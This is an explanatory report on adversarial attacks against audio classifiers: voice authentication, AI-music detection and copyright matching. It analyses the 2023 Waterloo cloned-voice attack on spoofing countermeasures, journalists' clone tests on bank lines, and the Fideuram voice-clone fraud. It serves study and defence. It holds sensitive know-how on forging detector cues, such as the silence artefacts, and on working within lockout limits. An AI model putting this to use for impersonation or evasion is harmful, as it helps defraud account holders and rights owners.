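# Adversarial audio against voice authentication, AI-music detection and copyright matching

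## How audio classifiers decide and how they can be misled

An audio classifier is a program that sorts recordings into two groups. Banks use such programs to check whether a caller is the account holder. Streaming services use them to find AI-generated tracks, and upload platforms use them to find copies of protected recordings. All of these programs make some mistakes on ordinary audio, but a person can also deliberately alter a recording to make the program misclassify it, sometimes with changes that no listener would notice. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers demonstrated this weakness in spam filters in 2004. Researchers have since found it in programs that handle images, video and speech.

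### From sound to score

A digital recording starts as a waveform, a long list of numbers (samples) that track air pressure over time. A CD holds 44,100 samples per second, and a traditional phone line carries 8,000. Engineers usually scale the samples to lie between −1 and 1.

The waveform contains everything in the recording, but waveforms are hard to compare because the same note sung twice produces two quite different ones. Many systems therefore compute a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. The program cuts the waveform into short overlapping pieces, uses a Fourier transform to calculate how strong each frequency is in each piece, and sets the results side by side. Time runs along one axis and frequency up the other, and brightness shows energy. A held flute note appears as a stack of horizontal lines, and a drum hit appears as a vertical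 stripe.

Speaker verification, AI-music detection and copyright matching follow the same steps. The program extracts features, a compact numerical summary of the sound, and computes a score from them. If the score is above a threshold, the answer is yes.

A speaker verification system accepts or rejects a claimed identity by comparing the speaker's voice with a stored voiceprint. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. The customer first supplies several speech samples, which a neural network turns into the voiceprint. The voiceprint is an embedding, a list of numbers designed to be similar for recordings of the same person. On a later call, the network computes a new embedding and the system scores its similarity to the voiceprint, often using the cosine of the angle between them, which is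 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

A similar voice may be synthetic, converted or replayed, so vendors add a countermeasure, a second classifier that separates such spoofed speech from live human speech. Amazon's caller-authentication service, Voice ID, scored voice similarity and spoofing risk separately until the company ended support in May 2026. AWS's *AuthenticationConfiguration* page documents an acceptance threshold that the operator could set from 0 to 100, and its *VoiceSpoofingRisk* page documents a separate score, on the same scale, for the likelihood of spoofing. Some systems also ask the caller to repeat a random phrase. In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, Kassis and Hengartner write the full test as three conditions that must all hold: the verifier accepts the voice, the countermeasure accepts it as live, and a speech-to-text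 program detects the right words.

An AI-music detector has no stored reference to compare a track with. Its developers may train a neural network on thousands of human and AI-made tracks until it gives the AI-made ones high scores, or they may look for an artefact pattern, the spectral peaks that an AI music generator's design leaves in its output. Watermarks and declared labels remove the need to infer a track's origin, provided that whoever made the track cooperates.

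Copyright matching compares a recording's audio fingerprint, a compact set of features, with those in a reference library. *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2019) describes the published design of the music-recognition app Shazam. The app records the positions of the spectrogram's peaks because peaks tend to survive noise and poor copying. Each element of the fingerprint covers only a short stretch of time, so a brief excerpt can still match. The score is in effect the number of matching elements, and the system treats two recordings as the same when enough elements match.

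### Two kinds of error

Scores for the two groups nearly always overlap, and then no threshold gets everything right. Take ten invented tracks and a detector that gives each a score between 0 and 1:

- AI-made tracks: 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.35
- human-made tracks: 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10

For an AI-music detector, the false negative rate is the share of AI tracks that it labels as human, and the false positive rate is the share of human tracks that it labels as AI. Moving the detector's threshold to lower one rate raises the other.

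| Threshold | False negative rate | False positive rate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 40% (2 of 5) | 0% (0 of 5) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 20% (1 of 5) | 20% (1 of 5) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.32 | 0% (0 of 5) | 40% (2 of 5) | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

At a threshold of 0.50, both error rates are 20%, which is this detector's equal error rate. Researchers like this figure because it lets them compare systems without first agreeing on a threshold, but an operator has little reason to run a service at the threshold where the two rates are equal.

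AUC, the "area under the curve", measures how well the scores separate the two classes over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen AI track has a higher score than a randomly chosen human track. The ten tracks make 25 pairs of one AI track and one human track, and the AI track has the higher score in 22 of them, so AUC is 0.88. Random guessing would give 0.5.

An F1 score describes a detector at a single threshold. It combines precision (the share of flagged tracks that really are AI-made) with recall (the share of AI-made tracks that the detector flags), as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). In the table, F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.32, where the detector wrongly flags two of the five human tracks, so a good F1 can hide a high false-positive rate. F1 also depends on the mix of tracks. In a catalogue of 900 human tracks and 100 AI tracks, the same detector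 at a threshold of 0.50 would flag 180 human tracks and 80 AI tracks. Precision would fall from 0.80 to 0.31 and F1 from 0.80 to 0.44, even though both error rates would stay the same.

A speaker verification system can make two kinds of error: false acceptance, when it lets an impostor in, and false rejection, when it turns away the real customer. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US government services, require a biometric system to accept no more than one impostor in 10,000 and recommend that it reject fewer than 5% of genuine users. The first limit applies to what testing standards call a zero-effort impostor, someone who presents their own face or finger without trying to imitate the real user. It does not cover active impersonation. NIST gives this as one reason for restricting biometrics in general, and it does not allow voice at all.

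Audio classifiers can make far more errors on deliberately altered inputs than on ordinary ones. In a 2018 experiment that Kamel and colleagues review, a speaker-verification network wrongly accepted 4.88% of ordinary inputs, but 94.63% after the experimenters tailored the inputs to the network.

### Adversarial examples and two simpler routes

Those altered inputs were adversarial examples: inputs altered on purpose so that a classifier gets them wrong. Write x for the original waveform, s for the function that computes the score and τ for the threshold. Somebody who wants to escape detection looks for a small change δ such that

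s(x) ≥ τ, but s(x + δ) < τ, with |δₜ| ≤ ε for every sample t.

For an impersonator, the two inequalities are reversed, so the score starts below the threshold and ends above it. The bound ε, or perturbation size, is the largest change allowed to any single sample. Kamel and colleagues cite tests in which a limit of 0.001, on a scale from −1 to 1, was enough to bring the accuracy of speaker-recognition systems close to zero, though the testers had full access to the models.

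A simple classifier illustrates why such a small change to the audio can be enough to mislead it. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the samples. Ten seconds of audio at 16,000 samples a second has 160,000 samples, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Someone who knows the weights can change each sample by 0.001 in whichever direction raises the score. Each change adds only 0.00001, but together they add 1.6. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 0.004, because its effects mostly cancel out. Neural networks are more complicated than weighted sums, but for small changes to the input they behave enough like them for the argument to carry over. A detector's tolerance of hiss is therefore poor evidence about its tolerance of adversarial examples.

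Synthetic speech causes errors differently. A good clone gets a high score because it resembles the customer's voice, which is what speaker verification measures. The attacker needs a recording of the victim but no knowledge of the system. Kamel and colleagues report that a few seconds of speech can now be enough, and they rate cloning as far more feasible against deployed systems than optimised perturbations. Testers have used cloned voices against bank and government phone lines. Attackers can also combine the two methods. The attack that Kassis and Hengartner published in 2023 starts from a cloned voice and then alters it to get past the fake-speech detector. ASVspoof 5, a public test of such detectors, also included adversarial attacks.

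Audio also undergoes ordinary edits, such as MP3 compression, equalisation, and changes in loudness, pitch or speed. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of eleven AI-music detectors, measures the effects of such edits separately from those of adversarial perturbations. This makes sense because the edits do not fit the formula above. Speeding up a song slightly changes nearly every sample, so the change is enormous when measured by ε, yet listeners still recognise the song. Speed changes can cause errors in Deezer's AI-music detector, and sped-up songs are also difficult for copyright matching. Musicians and fans often make these edits for reasons unrelated to classifiers, so an operator cannot infer intent from the edit alone.

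The limited evidence on real attackers, as opposed to researchers, suggests that they use crude methods when those work. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. The study did not cover audio, but attackers there have the same incentive to do no more work than necessary.

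### What makes an attack practical

An attack's success rate means little without the conditions behind it, most importantly how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the system's internals and can compute which changes move the score. Few fraudsters have that knowledge, but researchers still run white-box tests because, as NIST explains, they measure a system against its worst-case opponent. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the system's answers. In one common intermediate case, a service returns its score along with its answer. The score shows the attacker that a change has helped even when the answer stays the same, so it reveals much more than a bare accept or reject.

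Black-box attackers don't know how the model works inside, so they query it repeatedly. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is practical against a web service but not against a bank. Kassis and Hengartner assume lockout after a handful of failures. NIST's guidelines for other biometrics allow at most five consecutive failures before delays begin and 50 before the biometric is disabled, or ten and 100 if the system also checks for fakes.

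A transfer attack avoids the limit because it may need only one attempt on the real target. The attacker builds an adversarial example against a substitute model and then tries it on the target. This can work because models that learn the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries. Saadatpanah and colleagues at the University of Maryland attacked AudioTag and YouTube's Content ID this way. But transfer is unreliable. Liu and colleagues found that perturbations built against detectors that take the raw waveform carried over only weakly to neural detectors that take spectrograms. Saadatpanah and colleagues also warn that a change just big enough to fool the substitute is unlikely to fool an industrial system, so the attacker usually needs a larger, more audible one.

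An attack's success also depends on how the audio reaches the system. An uploaded file reaches the server without passing through a microphone, and speech sent through a banking app can arrive just as cleanly. A phone line adds noise and compression, which make an attack harder. Playing the sound aloud in a room is harder still. One attack that Kamel and colleagues review succeeded 98% of the time as a digital file but 50% of the time through a loudspeaker, even though its designers had allowed for room echo.

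| Condition | Caller check at a bank | AI-music detection | Copyright matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker sees | Accept or reject | A label; from some vendors also a score | Whether the platform reports a match |
| Tries | A handful before lockout | Repeat uploads, within the platform's limits | Repeat uploads, within the platform's limits |
| Time to prepare the audio | Seconds, if the phrase is random | As long as the uploader likes | As long as the uploader likes |
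| Route | App or phone line | Direct upload | Direct upload |
| Human listener | Only if someone reviews the call | The audience | The audience |

The uploader has the easier task on every row except the last. A fraudster on an automated line can submit audio that sounds dreadful, and has to convince a person only if the bank later plays back the recording. Someone who uploads music wants people to enjoy it, so an attack is less useful to them if it makes the music sound worse.

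Operators can make attacks harder by capping attempts and hiding scores. Hardening the classifier is more difficult. The best-established method is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and feed them back with the correct labels. Another method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, which gives a mathematical guarantee against changes below a certain size. NIST notes that both methods tend to lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. It also reports that one group of researchers broke 13 published defences by tailoring attacks to each one, so off-the-shelf attacks alone are a weak test of a defence.

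### Who gains from which error

A false acceptance at a bank gives a thief access to a customer's account. An AI-generated track that passes as human-made gives its uploader the audience, and perhaps the royalties, that a human musician would get. A missed copyright match lets someone use a recording that its owner could have blocked or made money from.

Errors in the other direction harm people who have done nothing wrong. A customer with a cold or a bad phone line can fail the voice check and, as Kamel and colleagues point out, must then go back to the PINs and security questions it was supposed to replace. A detector can label a musician's own playing as AI-generated, and a platform can block an upload that contains nothing protected.

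Operators set their thresholds according to the harm each kind of error would do, and the effect on attackers differs between systems. Biometric systems usually have strict thresholds, because a genuine user who is rejected can try again or prove identity in another way. A strict threshold inconveniences some genuine users, but it also makes impersonation harder. Copyright matching systems also require a high score to declare a match. Saadatpanah and colleagues argue that nearly all uploads contain nothing protected, so a system that flagged uncertain matches would block innocent people. An attacker trying to evade copyright matching starts above the threshold and has to bring the score below it, so a high threshold makes evasion easier. But it makes a forced match harder, where someone deliberately makes an innocent recording match so that the platform will block it, because that attack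 has to raise the score above the threshold.

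## The 2023 Waterloo attack on voice authentication

Kassis and Hengartner, computer scientists at the University of Waterloo in Canada, presented *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* at a leading security conference in 2023. Their attack alters a cloned voice to get it past the countermeasure. The same alterations work against many countermeasures, so the attacker does not need to study the target first. By the paper's calculations, an attacker would get into some systems within six tries 99% of the time, and into the most resistant ones 10% to 16% of the time.

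### Three checks under a bank's conditions

The attack is aimed at a phone line or banking app that asks each caller to repeat a random phrase. To get in, a recording x must satisfy

V(x, u) and C(x) and T(x, t).

Here u is the claimed customer, t is the requested phrase, V is the speaker verifier, C is the countermeasure, and T is the speech-to-text check. An old recording of the customer would pass V but fail T because it contains the wrong words. A stranger reading the phrase aloud would pass C and T but fail V. A good voice clone can say any phrase in the customer's voice, so it can pass both V and T, and only C can reject it.

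Kassis and Hengartner also set conditions that they consider realistic for a bank. The attacker gets three or six tries, roughly what a payment card or a locked phone allows. The attacker has only seconds to prepare each try and sees no score, but has about 15 minutes of the victim's recorded speech, enough to train a cloning program. An attack through the app also requires the victim's PIN and a phone modified to feed audio straight into the app, while an attack by phone call requires neither.

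### Why earlier attacks did not fit

Earlier attacks on speaker verification failed to meet at least one of these conditions. Many needed white-box access. Others queried the target hundreds or thousands of times, or took too long to compute a response to a new phrase. Kassis and Hengartner knew of one adversarial attack that had worked over the phone network, but it could only make a system misidentify a speaker, not impersonate a chosen victim.

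Kassis and Hengartner had relied on a transfer attack before, in *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021), where they reported success rates of up to 93.57% on systems whose internals they treated as unknown. In their 2023 paper, they called this approach impractical after building adversarial examples against one countermeasure, LCNN, and trying them on 13 others. A second copy of LCNN, trained on different data, accepted 3.16% of the cloned samples before the attack and up to 70.46% after it. But acceptance rates hardly changed for the four countermeasures that best tolerated random noise, and none exceeded 3.59%. Kassis and Hengartner concluded that earlier transfer rates were high mainly because the targets were so fragile that almost any noise could upset them.

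Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, argued that an attacker's changes can be audible as long as the recording is plausible, for instance as a call on a noisy line, and passes automatic checks. Some attacks edit the spectrogram directly and produce one that no real waveform could have, which a single line of code can detect. Travers and colleagues used "surreptitious" for adversarial examples that get past both listeners and such checks. They could make them with white-box access, but found it much harder without, because the attacker then has to approximate the classifier and every processing stage before it.

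### Cues that can be forged

Kassis and Hengartner avoided both queries and transfer by examining what countermeasures learn. In training, a countermeasure learns whatever separates the human recordings from the machine-made ones in its data. Some of those differences have little to do with how a human voice works, and ordinary audio processing can erase or imitate them. Countermeasures with quite different designs rely on similar cues, so one set of changes can work against many of them. Making the changes took about four seconds per attempt.

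Silence is the best-documented cue of this kind. All 14 countermeasures in the study were trained on ASVspoof 2019, a public collection of genuine and spoofed speech assembled for a detection contest. According to *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026), other researchers later noticed that the genuine recordings in that collection have longer silences at the start and end than the spoofed ones. A model given only the length of the opening silence did well above chance at telling the two apart. The organisers of the 2021 contest included hidden test sets without these silences, and the top-ranked systems did worse on them.

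Newer detectors can have the same weakness. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (June 2026), researchers altered three detectors' internal representations of pauses in fake speech to resemble those of pauses in genuine speech. With the threshold unchanged, one detector accepted 99.99% of fakes and another accepted 47%. The third was almost unaffected, so a detector can avoid depending on pauses in this way. The researchers worked inside the models, which a caller cannot do, so these figures measure how much the detectors relied on pauses and are not success rates for an attack.

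### The experiment

Kassis and Hengartner listened to a few thousand spoofed recordings from ASVspoof 2019 and kept 474 that sounded convincing. These imitated 48 speakers and came from 13 cloning programs. The researchers tested them, before and after alteration, on 14 open-source countermeasures and five speaker verifiers. Four verifiers used openly available software, and the fifth was Amazon's commercial service, Voice ID. They used products from Google and Microsoft for the speech-to-text check.

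| Classifier | Clones accepted before alteration | Clones accepted after alteration |
|---|---|---|
| WAV2VEC, the strongest countermeasure | 1.89% | 11.6% |
| MCG, the weakest countermeasure | 1.90% | 65.82% |
| WAV2VEC, over a phone line | 1.52% | 6.03% |
| Amazon Voice ID, verifier only | 69.15% | 65.3% |

WAV2VEC and MCG rejected unaltered clones equally well, but MCG accepted almost six times as many altered ones. Testing them only on ordinary spoofed speech would not have revealed this difference.

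The verifiers offered little protection even against the plain clones, accepting between 60% and nearly 100% of them. They accepted between 65% and 100% of the altered clones, so the alterations left the victim's voice largely recognisable. The researchers ran the speech-to-text check on only 25 altered samples. Google's program transcribed 19 of them closely enough to the originals and Microsoft's transcribed 24, an average success rate of 86% across the two.

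For the phone test, the researchers called a dummy call centre they had set up on Amazon's platform. The line reduced the sampling rate from 16,000 to 8,000 samples per second. Only eight of the 14 countermeasures worked tolerably on phone audio. WAV2VEC, which its developers had designed for phone lines, was by far the best. The other seven accepted 22% to 57% of the altered clones, but they also accepted 8% to 14% of the unaltered ones.

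Kassis and Hengartner then paired every countermeasure with every verifier, which gave 70 combinations, and counted the samples that passed both. They multiplied each result by 0.86 to allow for the speech-to-text check, then calculated the chance of getting in within three or six tries. For unaltered clones, the six-try figure never exceeded 21.72%. For altered clones, it ranged from 9.55% to 99.33%. The paper describes RawDARTS with Voice ID, at 15.55%, as the strongest pairing, but its own table has lower figures for three other countermeasures paired with Voice ID, the lowest being for LCNN.

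The LCNN results show why it matters to test the checks together. LCNN accepted 17.93% of the altered clones, and Voice ID accepted 65.3%. If their errors were independent, about 11.7% of the clones would have passed both. The published six-try figure implies that only about 1.9% did, so most of the clones that LCNN accepted must have failed Voice ID.

### Six tries at one account

Nobody in the study made six attempts on the same account. The six-try figures come from a formula. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then all n tries fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success is

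1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For MCG paired with one of the open-source verifiers, the paper reports a success rate of 90.07% after three tries. The chance of three failures is then 0.0993. Its cube root, the chance of one failure, is about 0.463, so p is about 0.537. The chance of six failures is 0.0993², or 0.0099, which gives the reported 99.01%. The headline figure of 99% thus corresponds to a success rate of about 54% on a single try. For RawDARTS with Voice ID, p is about 2.8%, which gives 8.1% after three tries and 15.55% after six.

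Kassis and Hengartner defend treating the six tries as independent on the grounds that an attacker can choose from many cloning programs and many recordings of the victim. But all six tries target the same customer and the same countermeasure. If that customer's voice is hard to clone, or the countermeasure detects a trace that most cloning programs leave, a first failure makes a second more likely.

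The effect can be large. The table below keeps the average single-try rate at 53.7% but spreads it over customers in three invented ways.

| Success rate per try | Accounts entered within 3 tries | Accounts entered within 6 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 53.7% for every customer | 90.1% | 99.0% |
| 90% for half of customers, 17.4% for the rest | 71.8% | 84.1% |
| 100% for 53.7% of customers, 0% for the rest | 53.7% | 53.7% |

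Customers differ in how easily someone else can match their voice. Marras, Korus and colleagues (2022), in *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification*, built artificial "master voices" meant to match as many strangers as possible. On average, these matched 69% of the women and 38% of the men enrolled in a system whose threshold let in 1% of ordinary impostors. For attacks with several tries, Marras and colleagues checked whether any try had matched each user, rather than assuming the tries were independent. The Waterloo researchers had about ten samples per speaker, enough for a similar count.

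The formula can also give too low a figure. Marras and colleagues chose each new voice to match people the previous ones had missed, and an attacker who varied their tries similarly could do better than independent guesses. For repeated attempts on one customer with one method, though, the formula probably gives too high a figure. The single-try rates are safer to compare.

### What the study could not test

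The 474 samples were the best of several thousand, so the results apply to attackers who have a good clone. That was a generous assumption with the cloning programs of 2019, but it is more realistic with those of 2026.

More seriously, the study included no commercial countermeasure. Kassis and Hengartner approached two vendors, Aculab and ID R&D, but neither replied. ID R&D had won the ASVspoof 2019 contest with an equal error rate of 0.22%, compared with 0.83% on the same data for the best open-source system in the study. Voice ID had no countermeasure of its own at the time, so its pairings with RawDARTS and the other countermeasures existed only in the laboratory.

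The researchers also had to choose Voice ID's threshold themselves, and they set it at the equal error rate of 6.45%. At that setting, Voice ID would accept about one ordinary impostor in 16, far more than a bank would tolerate. A stricter threshold would have rejected more of the clones, but many might still have passed. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a research-grade verifier set to accept one ordinary impostor in 10,000. It still accepted between 43.1% and 82.7% of unaltered clones, depending on the cloning program.

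Many call centres use a risk score instead of a plain yes or no. TechHQ's *Crunch time for countermeasures as voice cloning goes mainstream* describes commercial systems that give the agent a score, which can draw on hundreds of signals, including features of the caller's phone. Such a system could still rate a call as risky if a perfect voice came from an unfamiliar device. The three-check model does not represent this kind of scoring.

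Banks can also replay a disputed call, so the Waterloo researchers ran a listening test with 20 online participants. When both recordings in a pair were genuine and came from one person, participants thought they heard two different speakers 18% of the time. This rose to 30% when one recording was an unaltered clone and 50% when it was an altered clone. Kassis and Hengartner treat 50% as no better than guessing and conclude that listeners cannot spot the altered clones. But participants thought they heard different speakers almost three times as often with altered clones as with genuine recordings, so a replayed call might well arouse suspicion.

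### Defences and Amazon's response

Kassis and Hengartner tried several ways of blocking their own attack. They first removed silences from the audio before classifying it, so that the countermeasure could not rely on them. This raised the countermeasure's equal error rate to 24.34% even without an attack, which made it useless. They suspected that their silence-removal program had cut too much. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) describes a more successful approach that changed the training data instead. The detector's developers trimmed the silence from its training recordings and obtained a state-of-the-art result on ASVspoof 2019.

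Next they tried a countermeasure that ignores frequencies above 4,000 hertz, where speech carries less information. It accepted 0.63% of plain clones but 11.18% of altered ones, about as many as WAV2VEC. They did not test adversarial training because earlier studies had found that it stops working against unfamiliar attacks.

WAV2VEC on phone audio gave the best result. Its developers had added noise to its training data, and the phone line removed part of what the attack had changed. Kassis and Hengartner suggest that an app could simulate a phone line's losses before checking a recording. An acceptance rate of 6.03% is still high for a bank. Under the independence formula, an attacker would have a 31% chance of passing the countermeasure at least once in six tries, but would also have to pass the other two checks.

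Kassis and Hengartner reported their Voice ID results to Amazon, which then added a countermeasure. AWS's *Amazon Connect Voice ID now detects fraud risk from voice spoofing* (2022) announced the feature on 6 September 2022, without mentioning the Waterloo work. When the feature detected synthetic speech, it marked the call as high risk on the agent's screen but did not block the caller, leaving the next step to the company receiving the call.

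Accounts differ on whether the attack also defeated this new check. Biometric Update's *PhD student uses deepfake to pass popular voice authentication* reported that Amazon had added the check in response to the research and Kassis then got past it. The paper leaves that test to future work. The University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* describes a "recent test" on Amazon's system, with a 10% success rate for one four-second attack and more than 40% in under 30 seconds. Five independent tries at 10% each would give a 41% chance of at least one success, so the second number may also have been calculated. It is unclear whether the new check was running during that test.

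Hengartner's advice in the university's announcement was that companies using voice as their only proof of identity should consider adding others.

### Replication and later attacks

Pindrop, a company that sells voice security to call centres, reproduced the alterations with help from the Waterloo team. It reports that its detector caught 98.3% of the fully altered clones, and 99.2% when combined with voice authentication. Pindrop has a commercial interest in the result, and Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* reports that Amazon later recommended the company to Voice ID's customers. Pindrop also published no false positive rate with these figures, so it is unclear how many real customers its detector would flag. Still, this is the only published test of the Waterloo alterations on a commercial countermeasure, and Pindrop's detector did much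 better than any open-source system in the original study.

Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2025) at Deakin University in Australia report a more aggressive attack in *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)*, with success rates of 30% to 97% against combinations of verifier and countermeasure on ASVspoof 2019 samples. But the attack uses the target's responses to adjust the recording and may submit up to 300 versions, so a bank that locks the account after six failures would stop most of it.

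The Deakin paper criticises the Waterloo study, fairly, for reporting cumulative success over several tries, but its own comparison is questionable. It lists the Waterloo attack's success rates against two countermeasures, RawGAT-ST and RawDARTS, as 14.25% and 9.67%. In the Waterloo results, those are six-try rates for clones that the researchers had not altered. The rates for altered clones were 48.04% and 58.42% with the type of verifier named in the Deakin comparison.

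Attackers may not need such specialised methods. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *DeePen*, applied 17 ordinary audio edits with random settings to real and fake speech, without any access to the detectors. They tested six open-source detectors, several of which were types the Waterloo researchers had attacked, and a handful of commercial ones. At least one edit worked against each detector. Some edits made fakes pass as real, and others made real speech look fake. RawDARTS classified 99% of genuine ASVspoof recordings as genuine, but only 22% when background music was added, so a real customer calling from a café might be rejected. Retraining one detector on the edited audio made it more resistant to some of the edits but not all.

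The Waterloo attack had to disguise clones because countermeasures recognised them, but a clone from a program that a countermeasure's developers have never seen may need no disguise. Hong and colleagues trained a countermeasure on speech from three cloning programs, and its equal error rate on further speech from those three was 0.83%. The rate rose to 24.84% on a small set of 326 recordings that included speech from eight newer programs.

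## Cloned voices against bank and government phone lines

In 2023 and 2024, journalists used clones of their own voices to get into their own accounts at three UK banks and at Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency. They played the cloned speech without the adversarial changes that the Waterloo researchers made. A far more costly fraud at the Italian private bank Fideuram in 2026 also involved a cloned voice, but the fraudsters had to convince a person rather than an automated system.

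### The journalists' tests

In 2023 Joseph Cox, a reporter at the news site Vice, tested whether a cloned voice could get into his account at Lloyds Bank. He recorded about five minutes of his speech and cloned his voice with a free online service. The bank's automated line asked for his date of birth, then for the fixed phrase "my voice is my password". In Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*, Cox reports that the line rejected the clone several times before it accepted an adjusted version. He then had access to his balances and a list of recent transactions and transfers.

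Lloyds replied that Voice ID was optional, more secure than checks based on what a customer knows, and one of several security layers. The bank had seen no case of a fraudster using a synthetic voice against its customers. It also credited Voice ID with a significant fall in phone-banking fraud, but the article includes no figures.

Nick Evershed of Guardian Australia tried the same thing on Centrelink later that year. According to Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud*, he got into his account with a free tool and four minutes of audio. YourLifeChoices' *Major security threat in government voice recognition* notes that callers use the voiceprint along with other personal details. Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint* instructs callers to enter a customer access or reference number and then record a fixed phrase. About 3.8 million Centrelink customers and more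 than 7.1 million Australian Taxation Office customers had used a voiceprint by the end of February 2023.

Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, has kept the system. In *Making it easier to call us*, the agency says a voiceprint gives customers more security and lets them complete several transactions without speaking to staff. An impostor who passed the voice check could therefore complete those transactions without an employee hearing the call.

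In 2024, the BBC reporter Shari Vahl had an expert clone her voice from a radio interview. *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* describes how she played the clone to the automated phone lines of Santander and Halifax, and both accepted it. She first used studio speakers, but a later attempt with a basic tablet speaker at her kitchen table also worked. She called from her registered phone number, which Santander's system recognised before the voice check, so a criminal would have needed her unlocked phone as well as the clone.

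Santander and Halifax said voice ID was more secure than knowledge-based checks and that they also used other protections. Santander added that it had seen no fraud resulting from voice ID.

| Test | Voice check | What else the caller needed | What the clone opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vice on Lloyds, 2023 | Fixed phrase | Date of birth | Balances, recent transactions and transfers |
| Guardian Australia on Centrelink, 2023 | Fixed phrase | Customer number | Self-service account |
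| BBC on Santander and Halifax, 2024 | Fixed phrase | Registered phone | Phone banking, up to the caller's first request |

These tests show that a cloned voice could get in, but give little evidence of how often one would. Each journalist had good recordings, the right account details and only one customer to imitate. Cox does not say how many of his attempts failed. The Lloyds and Halifax tests may also have been of the same system, because the banks belong to the same group.

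All the lines used a fixed phrase, so a fraudster could prepare the recording days in advance rather than in the few seconds the Waterloo researchers allowed themselves.

None of the journalists reported moving money. But Vahl had interviewed a woman who trusted a criminal posing as her bank because he knew about her transactions. Read-only access to an account can reveal such details, so a fraudster who gets past voice authentication with a cloned voice can use what he finds to deceive the customer later.

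### The Fideuram fraud

Fideuram is the private-banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) describes a scam against Fideuram, citing two people familiar with the case. In February 2026, Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller using a clone of a senior lawyer's voice then confirmed the request. Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026) adds that the chairman knew the lawyer and thought he recognised the voice.

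The chairman told his finance department to make the transfers, and about €95 million went out within hours, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong. Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted other banks and the authorities, who helped it recover roughly €53 million. Reuters' sources said about €36 million was missing, some €6 million less than the difference between those two figures.

Neither account mentions a voice classifier, and the fraudsters appear to have deceived only people. They phoned the chairman directly instead of calling a line that authenticates customers. The finance department then acted on an instruction that did come from the chairman, so even perfect speaker verification would have accepted him. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment, and further details may emerge.

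The same kind of fraud has hit other companies. *The voice fraud threat to banking* (Goldstein and Sattar, 2026) describes a finance worker who transferred $25 million after hearing what seemed to be the company's chief financial officer. Better caller authentication at a bank does not protect an employee who receives such a call, but requiring someone to confirm large payments by calling a number already on file might.

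### NIST and the financial regulators

NIST's 2025 guidelines state, "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." In NIST's documents, "shall not" marks a prohibition rather than advice. Services may still use fingerprints and faces, but only alongside a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key holding a secret that the user can prove they possess. They must also offer a non-biometric method. NIST recommends testing that a biometric system accepts fewer than 7% of attempts with a fake.

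A private bank is free to ignore these guidelines, which NIST wrote for US government services.

Financial regulators have left banks more freedom. When Vice sent its video to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency warned that it would hold companies accountable for "shoddy practices", whatever technology they used, but it did not tell banks to stop using voice authentication. Similarly, the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' complaints but does not regulate banks, wrote in a case about Halifax that security systems were primarily a matter for the bank's commercial judgement. Jakimenko (2026) argues in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks* that the EU's AI Act has a "gaping hole" where rules on identity verification should be.

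Banking bodies have become more worried. Benda (2026) cited a joint industry report on AI-powered attacks against authentication in testimony to the US Senate's committee on ageing, and said that seeing or hearing someone "can no longer be treated as proof of identity".

### Who withdrew voice checks and who kept them

Amazon closed Voice ID to new customers on 20 May 2025, a year before it ended support. AWS's *Amazon Connect Monthly Newsletter* (2025) suggests one-time codes sent by text message as an alternative to Pindrop's products. Operators could not move their stored voiceprints to Pindrop, so callers had to enrol again.

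According to AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*, Voice ID checked for spoofing only if the operator had turned on fraud detection. Operators who used only speaker authentication did not get this check.

Microsoft set 30 September 2025 as the retirement date for speaker recognition in its Azure cloud service. It had told developers in *What is speaker recognition?* that the service was not intended to distinguish a live person from an imitation or a recording, so call centres using it had to find that protection elsewhere.

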